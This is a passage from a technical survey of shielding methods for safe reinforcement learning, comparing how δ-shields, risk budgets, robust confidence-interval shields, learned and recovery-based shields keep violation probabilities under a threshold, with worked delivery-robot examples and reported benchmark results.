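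No value of δ achieves this. In both stages, the risky action has a violation probability of 0.19 and the safe one 0.1, so the shield either allows both risks or blocks both. With ten such stages before the last one, a shield with δ = 0.5 would allow the risky action every time, and the agent could fail with probability 1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69. Whether the second risk is acceptable depends on whether the agent has already taken the first, but the δ-shield uses only the current state to decide which actions to allow.

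Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability. They mention a stricter rule, which assumes the worst behaviour after each action and allows the action only if the resulting violation probability is below a fixed limit. This rule can block every action. From the depot, the robot can still take the short road after waiting, or after driving out and coming back. The worst-case violation probability is therefore 0.1 for "wait", "long" and "short", and with a limit of 0.05 the robot has no allowed action.

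### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They observed ghosts in small mazes to estimate how likely each move is in a given situation, then used these estimates to build an MDP for each test maze. The shield only has to predict collisions, so these MDPs leave out the dots, which reduced the model for the largest maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

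Even that is too large to analyse as a whole. The shield therefore analysed only the next ten steps, evaluated each position separately and excluded ghosts too far away to arrive in time. It also computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. The short horizon is also justified because errors in the estimated ghost behaviour add up over longer periods.

The agent received 10 points for each dot, lost 1 point per step, and gained or lost 500 points at the end of the game. The results are averages over 300 training games:

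| Maze | Ghosts | Time to build the shield | Score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 min | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 min | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 min | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 h | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but the agent still won no games in the largest one. Three or four ghosts can surround the player, and by the time a collision is less than ten steps away, it may be too late to escape. The score in that maze rose because the agent survived longer and collected more dots.

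In a second task, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse with other forklifts. The researchers shielded only the crossings closest to the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The agent completed 16% of its training runs without a shield, 31% with two shielded crossings and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight crossings had little further effect.

A strict shield can also stop the agent from making progress. Jansen and colleagues therefore lower δ when the agent gets stuck and restore it once the agent advances. By their formula, lowering δ has no effect in states where the safest action has zero risk, unless δ reaches 0, in which case the shield blocks nothing.

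### Computing the shield while the agent moves

Most of the positions that a shield evaluates in advance never occur. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute the shield during the run. Their method suits agents that make a decision only now and then, such as a robot that has to choose a direction at each crossing. While the robot drives along a corridor, the computer does the following:

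1. It builds a small MDP of everything that could happen before the robot reaches the next crossing and for h steps afterwards, including the movements of other agents.
2. For each direction the robot could take at that crossing, it computes the lowest probability of a violation within this period.
3. When the robot arrives, it blocks the directions that are too dangerous, using either the δ rule or a fixed limit. If every direction exceeds the fixed limit, it allows the safest.

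If another agent commits to a route in the meantime, the computer can repeat the calculation with less uncertainty.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all its apples first without colliding. Across 200 calculations, the slowest took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps. A horizon of 20 steps took about three seconds in the worst case, and the time grew exponentially with longer horizons. By comparison, the shield for the largest Pac-Man maze took hours to build and had a horizon of only ten steps.

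With a horizon of 15, a simple learning agent never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield on, while an agent trained without a shield won 54.

A shield can miss dangers that lie beyond its horizon. With a horizon of one step, it would allow the short road, as the one-step check described earlier did. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decisions. The method also has no guaranteed limit on computing time, so the agent needs a safe way to wait if the result is late.

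The next experiment tested whether a shielded agent learns to be safe by itself. One agent's rewards encouraged it to cut off the other snake, which was risky. Some versions also received a penalty of 100 for every action the shield blocked. The table gives the number of wins in 1,000 games after training. The shield in the last column blocked any action with a violation probability above 0.01, unless no safer action was available.

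| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 870 | 913 |
| shield with a limit of 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| same shield, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| shield with a limit of 0.5, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent that had also trained without one did best. Penalties for blocked actions helped the others only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that such penalties are harder to learn from because a blocked action may be several steps away from the collision it could cause. With a shield, all four agents performed about equally well and never lost through a collision.

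### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

A classical shield makes every policy safe and never changes a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can do both.

Their MDP has five states. From the start, chance moves the agent to a left or a right state, each with probability 0.5. In both of these, one action leads to a good end state and the other to a bad one. With ν = 0.5, only one of the four deterministic policies is unsafe:

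| Action on the left | Action on the right | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0 |
| bad | good | 0.5 |
| good | bad | 0.5 |
| bad | bad | 1 |

Suppose the agent arrives on the left and picks the bad action. It may be following the policy in the second row, which is safe, so a shield that never interferes with a safe policy has to allow the action. By the same argument with the third row, the shield has to allow the bad action on the right. But then the shield also allows the policy in the last row, which violates the rule with certainty.

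The shield cannot distinguish the second row from the last, because the two policies differ only on the right and the agent went left in this run. The violation probability depends on what the agent would do in every possible run, but the shield observes only one. Remembering the whole history doesn't help, because both policies produce the same history on the left.

The same idea works for smaller thresholds. For ν = 0.05, the first step can lead to the bad state with probability 0.025, to the left and right states with probability 0.025 each, and otherwise to the good state. One bad action then brings the total probability of reaching the bad state to exactly 0.05, and two bring it to 0.075. The argument fails at ν = 0 because no safe policy can take a bad action on either side.

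### Assuming the best or the worst about other runs

Since a shield can't observe the other runs, it has to make an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in all other runs, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible in them.

Let V_max(s) be the highest violation probability that any policy can cause from state s. A choice d is an action or a random mixture of actions, and Q_min(s, d) and Q_max(s, d) are the lowest and highest violation probabilities that remain possible after the agent makes choice d in state s. For a run that has passed through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_t with the choices d₀, d₁, …, d_t,

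incurred risk = Σ Pr(run up to step k) × (Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)),

incurred safety = Σ Pr(run up to step k) × (V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k)),

where the sums run over all steps from 0 to t. The incurred risk measures how much more dangerous the agent's choices were than the safest ones. The optimistic shield allows a choice as long as the incurred risk, including that choice, is at most ν − V_min(s₀). The incurred safety measures how much safer the choices were than the most dangerous ones. The pessimistic shield allows a choice once the incurred safety is at least V_max(s₀) − ν. When either shield blocks a choice, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

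For the delivery robot with ν = 0.05, V_min(s0) = 0 and V_max(s0) = V_max(s1) = 0.1, so both limits are 0.05.

| Choice | Incurred risk (at most 0.05) | Incurred safety (at least 0.05) | Result with either shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" at the depot | 0.1 | 0 | blocked |
| "careful" in s1, after "long" | 0.02 | 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08 | allowed |

"Wait", "long" and "back" are always available because they are the safest actions in their states. With either shield, the robot can therefore take the long road, drive carefully and deliver with probability 0.98. The classical shield and the δ-shield both prevent this.

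The two shields give different results when the robot chooses at random. According to the linear program, the fastest policy for ν = 0.05 takes the short road with probability 0.375 and otherwise drives carefully on the long road. The random choice has an incurred risk of 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.0375. Choosing "careful" on the long road then adds 0.625 × 0.02 = 0.0125, for a total of exactly 0.05, so the optimistic shield allows the policy. The pessimistic shield blocks the random choice because its incurred safety is 0, and always sends the robot down the long road.

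But the optimistic shield also allows unsafe policies. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin between "wait" and "long". After "wait", it takes the short road. After "long", it drives back to the depot and then takes the short road. Each of these runs has probability 0.5 when the robot chooses "short", so the run's incurred risk is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the shield allows both. The robot always takes the short road, so it crashes with probability 0.1, twice the threshold.

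The pessimistic shield prevents this but can be needlessly strict. If the robot tosses the same coin and wants to drive carefully after "long", the incurred safety is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, so the shield blocks "careful". This calculation assumes that the robot takes the short road in the other half of the runs, which would bring the total violation probability to 0.06, but the shield would have blocked the short road there too.

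Heck and colleagues prove that the pattern in these examples is general. The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices along any single run are compatible with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe and blocks a choice only if the choices so far are compatible with some unsafe policy. With ν = 0, both become the classical shield.

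### Building a shield from logs

A safe shield can be more permissive than the pessimistic one if it fixes in advance where the agent may take risks. In the five-state MDP, it could allow the bad action on the left but never on the right, or the reverse. It could also split the risk, for instance by allowing the bad action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. Each of these shields would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated. They prove that a saturated shield exists whenever some policy is safe for the given MDP and threshold, but they have no general algorithm for computing one.

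They instead approach a saturated shield step by step, using a log of what the agent has tried to do. Each entry contains a history and the choice the agent made next. The procedure starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and takes the entries in order:

1. Add the new choice to the allowed ones, together with the choices that led to it.
2. Compute the highest violation probability that any policy can now reach using only allowed choices.
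3. Keep the addition if this probability is at most ν, and discard it otherwise.

For the delivery robot with ν = 0.05, an entry with "short" at the depot would raise the worst case to 0.1, so the procedure discards it. An entry with "long" followed by "careful" raises the worst case only to 0.02, so the procedure keeps it. If the log also contains the coin toss that picks the short road with probability 0.375, followed by "careful" when the robot takes the long road, the worst case becomes 0.05, which is still acceptable.

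The finished shield depends on the order of the log. In the five-state MDP, whichever bad action appears first gets the whole risk allowance, and the procedure then rejects the other. A designer can therefore filter the log so that useful choices come first. For every log entry processed, the finished shield makes the same decision as some saturated shield.

The procedure also works without an existing log. The agent starts with the most cautious shield, and after each episode the computer logs the choices the agent proposed and updates the shield. A risky choice is therefore unavailable the first time the agent proposes it, even if the updated shield allows it in later episodes.

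Updating the shield in the middle of an episode would be faster but unsafe. In the five-state MDP, an agent that goes left has an empty log for the right, so an immediate update would allow the bad action. The same would happen to an agent that goes right. An agent that always picks the bad action would then be certain to violate the rule in its first episode.

A shield can also ignore the history and store its decisions by current state only. This memoryless shield can apply what it learns from one run to every later visit to the same state. But it can't restrict a risky action to agents that have avoided risk so far, which the three-stage example requires.

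### How much the shields allow in practice

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four models: a 5 × 3 corridor with slippery cells and a pit, two drone delivery tasks, and a power management problem with a limited battery. Each model had a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent and one that acted at random. In every model, some policy could avoid all violations. The shields built from logs used a million steps of the agent's behaviour.

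The greedy agent in the corridor had a violation probability of 0.125 without a shield. With ν = 0.1, the shields gave these results:

| Shield | Choices left unchanged | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| classical | 2.0% | 0.000 |
| δ-shield | 2.0% | 0.000 |
| pessimistic | 2.0% | 0.000 |
| memoryless, built from a log | 2.0% | 0.000 |
| built from a log | 20.2% | 0.100 |
| updated after each episode | 20.4% | 0.100 |
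| optimistic | 20.9% | 0.101 |

The log-built shield left ten times as many choices unchanged as the classical shield and used the full risk allowance. The figures for the optimistic and pessimistic shields and for the shield with updates come from simulations, so small differences between them are not meaningful. The gain was larger for the greedy agent in the bigger drone task at ν = 0.2, where the log-built shield left 74% of choices unchanged and the classical shield 16%.

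The optimistic shield failed badly with random agents. In the bigger drone task, it changed almost none of the random agent's choices, and the violation probability was about 0.78 even with ν = 0.01. A random agent spreads its risk over a huge number of possible runs, each so improbable that its incurred risk stays within the limit. The robot's fair coin toss has the same effect on a small scale.

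An additive version of the δ-shield, which limits the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio, can allow risk even when the safest action has none. In practice it often behaved like the classical shield or like no shield at all. In the power management task, it changed none of the greedy agent's choices, so the violation probability remained 0.479 at every threshold, including 0.01.

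Logs were less useful for agents that rarely repeated themselves. For the random agent in the smaller drone task, the log-built shield allowed 72% of choices even at ν = 0.2, no more than the classical one. The memoryless shield allowed 81%, probably because it does not need the agent to repeat a whole path. It also did better for the random agent in the power management task.

The log-built shields needed up to about 430 megabytes of memory, while the classical shield never needed more than 11. In most cases, 40,000 steps were enough to get close to the final share of allowed choices. Long episodes slowed the shield with updates. In the smaller drone task, it handled about 2,200 choices per second with 10-step episodes but 300 with 200-step episodes.

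### A risk budget in the state

The impossibility result assumes that the agent submits only its current choice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by making the agent also declare how much risk it will take later. They add a number q to the state, which serves as a risk budget. At the start, q equals the safety threshold. At every step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and assigns a new budget to each state it might reach. Two conditions apply:

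- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current budget.
- No state receives a budget below the lowest violation probability achievable from it.

A violation state always needs a budget of 1, and so does the slide b. The delivered state g needs none.

With a budget of 0.05 at the depot, the robot has these options, among others:

| Choice at the depot | Budget used by the short road | Budget left for s1 |
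|---|---|---|
| short | 0.1 | not allowed |
| long | 0 | 0.05 |
| short with probability 0.375, otherwise long | 0.0375 | 0.0125 / 0.625 = 0.02 |
| short with probability 0.5, otherwise long | 0.05 | 0 |

In s1, "careful" needs a budget of 0.02, so the robot can drive carefully after the second and third choices but not after the last. The third choice is the optimal policy from the linear program and uses the whole budget.

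The budget also rules out the coin toss that caused the optimistic shield to err. To take the short road after both "wait" and "long, back", the robot would need a budget of 0.1 in each case, so the weighted average would be 0.1, twice what it has. In the five-state MDP, the agent has to divide its budget before it knows whether it will go left or right. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

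Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the current state and budget has a violation probability of at most the initial budget. This holds because the average budget over all runs never rises. Every run that has crashed holds a budget of 1, so with an initial budget of 0.05, at most 5% of runs can have crashed by any step. The guarantee also holds during training, since it covers every such policy, not only the final one.

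The calculation of minimum budgets must never underestimate them, or the agent could enter a state with less budget than any action there requires. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use methods with guaranteed upper bounds, such as interval iteration, instead of ordinary value iteration. They also require that in every state, at least one action has an average minimum budget no higher than the state's own, so an agent that meets the conditions always has an allowed choice.

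The result is an ordinary MDP, so standard algorithms such as PPO can train an agent on it without a penalty for violations. The best policy in this MDP earns nearly as much reward as the best policy that satisfies the threshold, and the gap shrinks as the upper bounds become more accurate. When the allowed violation probability is 0, the method is almost the same as the classical shield.

In return, the agent faces a harder learning problem. The budget can take any value in a continuous range, so even the five-state delivery example has infinitely many states. The agent also has to learn how to divide its budget, in addition to which road to take.

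The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model's transition probabilities. If careful driving caused a slide in 6% of runs instead of the modeled 2%, the shield would still count the risk as 0.02. A robot allowed a violation probability of 0.05 could then take the long road every time and exceed that threshold without the shield blocking any action.

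## Shields when the transition probabilities are unknown

A shield built on wrong transition probabilities can let the robot exceed its safety threshold. Suppose the true probability that careful driving causes a slide is 0.08, but the designer enters 0.02 and sets ν to 0.05. A risk-budget shield then allows the robot to take the long road every time, with a true violation probability of 0.08. It also allows the linear program's mixture of the two roads, under which the robot crashes with probability 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.08 = 0.0875.

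This mistake is easy to make with little data. A designer who tries "careful" 50 times and sees one slide will estimate the probability of a slide as 0.02. If the true probability is 0.08, 50 trials still produce at most one slide about 8% of the time.

### Shielding against every plausible model

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each transition probability with a range. The result is a robust MDP, in which every action has a set of possible transition probabilities. They treat it as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary chooses probabilities from these sets. The shield takes four steps to build:

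1. Try each action many times in a simulator, or use past records, and count the next states.
2. Compute a confidence interval for every transition probability from the counts.
3. For each state, compute the lowest violation probability that the agent can guarantee against the adversary. This value is 1 in a violation state, and elsewhere V_rob(s) = min over a of max over p of Σ p(s′) × V_rob(s′), where p ranges over the probabilities that the intervals allow for action a.
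4. Build a risk-budget shield from these values. The agent may make a choice only if, under the worst probabilities, the average new budget is at most the current one.

The intervals are computed with the Clopper–Pearson method. If the true probability of a slide were at the upper end of a 95% interval, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of slides or fewer. If it were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number or more.

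The table shows this for "careful" when 2% of the trials end in a slide. The last column shows how often the robot may choose "careful" in s1 with a budget of 0.05.

| Trials | Slides | 95% interval | Highest allowed probability of "careful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.0005 to 0.1065 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.0024 to 0.0704 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.0055 to 0.0504 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 5 | 0.0065 to 0.0461 | 1 |

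After 100 trials, the robot may drive carefully in 71% of runs, since 0.71 × 0.0704 ≈ 0.05. In the other runs it must turn back and wait at the depot forever, because it has no budget left. It may drive carefully every time only if the upper end of the confidence interval is at most 0.05. At this rate of slides, 200 trials are slightly too few and 250 are enough. Even if the robot never slid, the designer would need 72 trials.

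If careful driving fails with probability 0.08, only about one in 23,000 sets of 250 trials will contain five or fewer slides, so the shield will almost certainly restrict the action. But the shield will also restrict it 38% of the time on a safe road, where the true probability is 0.02.

These figures are for "careful" alone. To be 95% confident in the whole model, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues divide the permitted 5% error among all transitions. The delivery example has four uncertain transitions, two for "short" and two for "careful", so each is allowed 1.25%. With that smaller allowance, 300 trials with six slides are no longer enough, but 350 with seven are.

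### What the robust guarantee means

The soundness theorem states that every policy the shield allows meets the threshold for all probabilities within the intervals. The agent also always has at least one allowed choice. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the guarantee applies to the real robot from its first training episode.

The 95% confidence applies to the data, not to individual runs. The trials are misleading with a probability of up to 5%, and the shield may then be too lenient in every run. Counting both sources of error, the chance that a newly built robot crashes in a given run could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975.

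The optimality theorem limits how much reward can be lost by using the shield. If step 3 gives exact values, then for any policy that meets the threshold for all probabilities within the intervals, the shield allows a policy with equal reward. With approximate upper bounds, the loss is at most 2 × B × e / (e + m), where B is the largest possible total reward, e is the largest error in the bounds, and m is the gap between the threshold and the bound at the start. For B = 1, e = 0.001 and m = 0.05, the loss is at most about 0.039. If the designer builds the shield from a simplified model, the theorem also requires that each history in the simplified model match only one real history.

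The theorem doesn't guarantee that the shield will allow a policy that is safe but hasn't been proven safe. After 100 trials, for example, the shield still stops the robot from always driving carefully, even if the true slide probability is 0.02. A further theorem shows that this loss shrinks as the intervals narrow.

Transitions that never occurred in the trials are a separate problem. If "wait" kept the robot at the depot in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials, the interval still allows a 0.4% chance of something else, such as a slide. In the worst case, a robot that waits forever would then be certain to crash. The designer can avoid this by listing the possible transitions in advance, or by assuming that every possible transition has at least a minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.01, 368 trials of "wait" with the same result rule out any other result at the 95% level.

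Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields on a media streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pac-Man, using two versions of each. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. Every robust shield they could build met the required safety level, whatever the sample size. With few samples, rewards were low, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the intervals were too wide for any shield to meet the threshold. A shield built from simple averages often earned high rewards but frequently missed the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. The safety measurements are coarse because each evaluation used 15 episodes, so a single violation lowers the measured safety by almost seven percentage points.

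### Rebuilding the shield as data arrive

Without a simulator, the agent can collect the data itself. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learn an MDP from the agent's traces and rebuild the shield after every 1,000 episodes. They don't assume that the designer knows which states the model needs.

The designer first specifies which observations matter for safety. In the grid tasks, these are the type of ground and whether there is a pit in each neighbouring cell. The IOALERGIA algorithm arranges the recorded traces in a tree, where traces with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges two points in the tree if a statistical test finds no difference between what happened after them. The merged points become the states of the MDP, and the observed frequencies become its transition probabilities.

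The shield looks two steps ahead and allows an action if its probability of staying safe is at least 0.95 times that of the safest action. With an accurate model of the delivery example, it would block "short", which stays safe with probability 0.9, and allow "careful", which stays safe with probability 0.98. If careful driving really failed with probability 0.08, the shield would block it once the model reflected this.

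Violations still occur early in training, because the first shield allows everything. If the robot took the short road in each of the first 1,000 episodes, it would crash about 100 times before the first real shield existed. Later shields also treat an action as harmless if the agent has never tried it in that state. The opposite assumption would prevent exploration, so Tappler and colleagues recommend it only for the final shield, after training.

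A learned shield can also be too strict and never recover. Suppose the robot tried "careful" ten times and slid once. The estimated probability of staying safe would be 0.9, and the shield would block the action. The robot would then collect no more data that could correct the estimate.

The researchers compared shielded and unshielded agents on 24 slippery grids, training each for 30,000 episodes. At first, both fell into pits almost every time on the larger zigzag maps. On a mid-sized zigzag map, the shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while the unshielded ones took about twice as long. On the two largest, the unshielded agents never reached the goal reliably. But on the largest map, the number of violations at the end of training still varied widely between shielded agents, possibly because some learned models missed relevant dangers. The shield made almost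 no difference on maps where the best routes stayed away from the pits.

### Learning the risk without a model

An agent can also estimate the danger of each action without estimating transition probabilities. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) combines such an estimate with a risk budget. A neural network, the cost critic, learns the lowest expected discounted cost that can follow each action. The designer only has to supply a cost signal and a limit.

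When the agent proposes a choice that exceeds its budget, the shield mixes it with the action that is safest by the critic's estimate. Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.05 and always proposes the short road. With an accurate critic and no discounting, the shield lets it take that road with probability 0.5 and makes it wait otherwise, which lowers the expected cost from 0.1 to 0.05. If the critic's estimate for the short road were wrongly 0.04, the shield would not intervene.

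The main theorem makes this dependence explicit. The expected discounted cost is at most the starting budget plus

2 × Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound. This is useless if a violation costs 1 and can happen only once. To keep the addition below 0.01, the error would have to be below 0.00005 for every state and action. The bound therefore promises little early in training, when the critic is inaccurate, and nobody knows Δ exactly. The designer can start with a smaller budget as a precaution. Even with a perfect critic, the theorem limits discounted cost, which the robot can lower by waiting before it takes the short road.

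The shield is guaranteed to allow the best policy only in deterministic environments. In the model-based version from the previous section, the agent chooses how to divide its budget among the possible next states. Without a model, it doesn't know those states in advance, so the critic's estimates determine the division.

ProSh performed better than this bound suggests on six simulated robot tasks with cost limits of 5 or 10 per episode. Average costs stayed below the limit throughout training in two speed-limited running tasks, and after a brief initial period in two circling tasks. In the two tasks with goals and hazards, average costs were close to or below the limit, but the spread across three seeds extended above it. PPO-Saute, which also tracks a safety budget, was the only safe method in those two tasks, but it earned almost no reward. CPO and FOCOPS earned more reward there than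 ProSh but exceeded the limit.

### Keeping a way back to safety

Goodall and Belardinelli train two policies at once, a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of a violation. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate is below a limit ε_t for that step, the agent may take the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

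Their safety theorem requires the step limits to add up to at most ν and the backup policy's own risk at the start to be below ν. These conditions are not sufficient. Suppose a robot's only action at the start fails with probability 0.04, and at the next step it can choose between a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.024. With ν = 0.05 and a limit of 0.025 for each of the two steps, both conditions hold. The robot has to take the first risk and the shield allows the second, so the total risk can reach 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.024 ≈ 0.063, which exceeds ν. The guarantee holds if the backup policy's starting risk and all the step limits add up to at most ν. The delivery robot can easily meet this condition because its backup policy can wait at the depot without any risk.

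Dividing ν equally among the steps can be too strict. If delivery episodes last up to five steps, each step gets a limit of 0.01 and the shield blocks "careful". Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also use a running budget that shrinks by the immediate risk of each step.

What the shield can promise depends on how it estimates the risk:

- In the exact mode, the designer knows all transition probabilities, so the shield can meet the threshold from the start.
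- In the model-based mode, the agent estimates the probabilities from counts. The shield meets each step limit with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
- In the model-free mode, the agent learns the risk directly. The theorem promises correct decisions only in the limit of endless training, and only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

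All three need a known horizon within which any unacceptable risk becomes visible. For the delivery robot, two steps are enough, since a crash follows one step after a slide. The number of trials needed in the model-based mode is far less practical. With a two-step horizon, a permitted error of 0.01 and 95% confidence in the estimates, the formula in the proof gives about 770,000 trials of every action in every state. Trying "short" that many times would cause about 77,000 crashes.

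The convergence proof also assumes that rewards are never negative, because the agent gives rejected actions a value of 0. If the delivery robot lost 1 point per step and earned nothing for delivering, a rejected action would have a higher value than any allowed one.

The following results are averages over ten seeds for the last 100 training episodes. Each cell gives the safety probability and then the reward:

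| Task | Required safety | Model-based | Model-free | Q-learning without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| media streaming | 0.96 | 0.985 / −22.9 | 0.961 / −21.7 | 0.000 / −0.02 |
| bridge crossing | 0.95 | 0.998 / 1.00 | 0.998 / 1.00 | 0.368 / 0.30 |
| large grid with bombs | 0.99 | 0.986 / 18.5 | 0.980 / 21.4 | 0.000 / 32.7 |
| small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.984 / 0.06 | 0.894 / 0.91 | 0.396 / 0.99 |

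Both modes fell short of the required level in four of the nine tasks, mostly by one or two percentage points. The paper attributes such gaps mainly to larger state spaces. In Pac-Man, the model-based shield came close to the required level but left the agent with almost no reward.

With known probabilities, recovery-based shielding earned more reward than the risk-budget shield in all four tasks the paper compares, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid with bombs. Goodall and Belardinelli say this is because an agent has trouble learning how to divide a budget among many possible next states. Each method fell short of the required safety in one task, by about the measurement error.

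They also tested a version with a learned neural model of the environment on Seaquest, the submarine game. The rule was that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shielded learner's violation rate was 2.5 per 10,000, compared with 17.9 for the same learner without a shield. The shielded learner also scored slightly higher, at 2,700 against 2,440. This version allowed a risk of 0.01 at every step of episodes up to 27,000 steps long, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the risk over a whole game.

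### Shielding whole manoeuvres

Some safety rules are easy to check one step ahead but hard to use for planning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules to shield options, which are fixed behaviours of several steps, such as "drive to the next crossing". The designer supplies the options and a logic program that uses sensor readings to compute the probability that the next action is safe. The paper assumes that the rules are correct and, in its experiments, that the sensors make no errors.

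A critic learns the probability that the agent completes an option without breaking a rule. After each step, it multiplies the safety of that step by 1 if the option has ended, or by the estimated safety of the remaining steps if the option continues. Ascari and colleagues prove that this calculation has a unique solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps, but they don't prove an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

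The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results. Suppose the robot chooses each of the two roads with probability 0.5, and completes the short road safely with probability 0.9 and the long road with probability 0.98. The shield lowers the probability of choosing the short road only from 0.5 to 0.479, and the violation probability falls from 0.06 to 0.058. The shield blocks an option only if its estimated safety is 0. The critic ignores what happens after an option ends, so an option that ended in the slide b would count as safe.

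The tests used two simulated city maps where pedestrians blocked some routes during school hours. On one map, the car repeated its previous action with probability 0.3 instead of obeying the agent, so it could fail to brake in time. There, learning the critic during training led to 75% fewer violations than a one-step shield, and training the critic beforehand led to 98% fewer. All methods reached nearly the best possible reward. On the larger map, the agents with one-step shields committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Option shielding reached it with 83% fewer violations than a method that adjusts a penalty during training, even when the critic started untrained.

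### What each method can promise during training

| Method | What the designer must supply | Promise during training |
|---|---|---|
| robust shield | samples of every action that affects safety, and either the possible transitions or their minimum probability | violation probability at most ν from the first episode, if the intervals contain the true probabilities |
| shield from learned automata | observations that capture the dangers | none |
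| ProSh | a cost signal and a limit | expected discounted cost within the budget, plus a margin that depends on the critic's error |
| recovery, exact | all transition probabilities and a horizon | violation probability at most ν, if the backup policy's starting risk and the step limits together are at most ν |
| recovery, model-based | a horizon and a backup policy that is safe enough at the start | the same with high probability, but only after enough trials of every action |
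| recovery, model-free | a horizon and a backup policy that is safe enough at the start | none after any fixed amount of training |
| option shield | options, correct rules and reliable sensors | none, although riskier options become less likely |

A designer who needs a limit on violations from the first episode therefore has to obtain the evidence before training. The p-safe method of Mazumdar and colleagues can gather it during training, but it requires a known safe action in every state next to the forbidden set. For the delivery robot, 250 real trials of "careful" would cause about five crashes. Running the trials in a simulator avoids those crashes, but the intervals then describe the simulated road. They account for error from having too few trials, but not for error from simulating a road that is less slippery than the real one.

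## Testing a trained policy near the violating states

A designer who receives a trained policy without a shield, a model of the environment or any guarantee from training can only check its safety by running it. Runs from the usual starting state reveal little, because most never come near a violation. Testers therefore search for dangerous states and start the agent there.

### How much a clean record proves

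Suppose a policy completes n independent runs without a violation. If its violation probability is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 clean runs the bound is about 0.03. A safety threshold of ν = 0.05 takes 59 clean runs, a threshold of 0.001 takes 2,995, and one in a million takes about three million. (The previous section needed 72 clean trials for 0.05 because its intervals allowed an error of only 2.5% on each side.)

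A policy can also avoid violations in testing by luck. When the delivery robot drives carefully on the long road, it crashes in 2% of runs, but a test of 100 runs still has a 13% chance of containing no crash.

Suppose a policy reaches a dangerous state in 1% of its runs and makes a fatal mistake there half the time. Its violation probability is 0.5%, so there is a 61% chance that 100 ordinary runs will contain no violation. If the tester starts the agent in the dangerous state, the chance of seeing no violation in ten runs is about 0.1%. To estimate the policy's overall violation probability, the tester multiplies the failure rate from these runs by the 1% chance of reaching that state.

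*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) builds on this idea with a method that uses related but less robust agents to find situations where failure is likely. The method concentrates the tests on those situations and still produces an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. It took minutes to hours for a simulated humanoid and a simulated car, while ordinary evaluation took days.

### Searching for a way to the goal

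The method in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* finds dangerous states without using the agent at all. Tappler and colleagues run a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before trying another:

1. In the current state, try each action several times and observe the next states.
2. Whenever a next state is new, continue the search from there.
3. At an unsafe state, go back one step and try something else. If a state has nothing left to try, abandon it and go back further.
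4. Stop at the first goal state.

The reference trace is the path to the goal without the abandoned branches. The search records a state on this trace as a boundary state if it had to return there from an abandoned neighbour. The tester needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, but it doesn't need transition probabilities.

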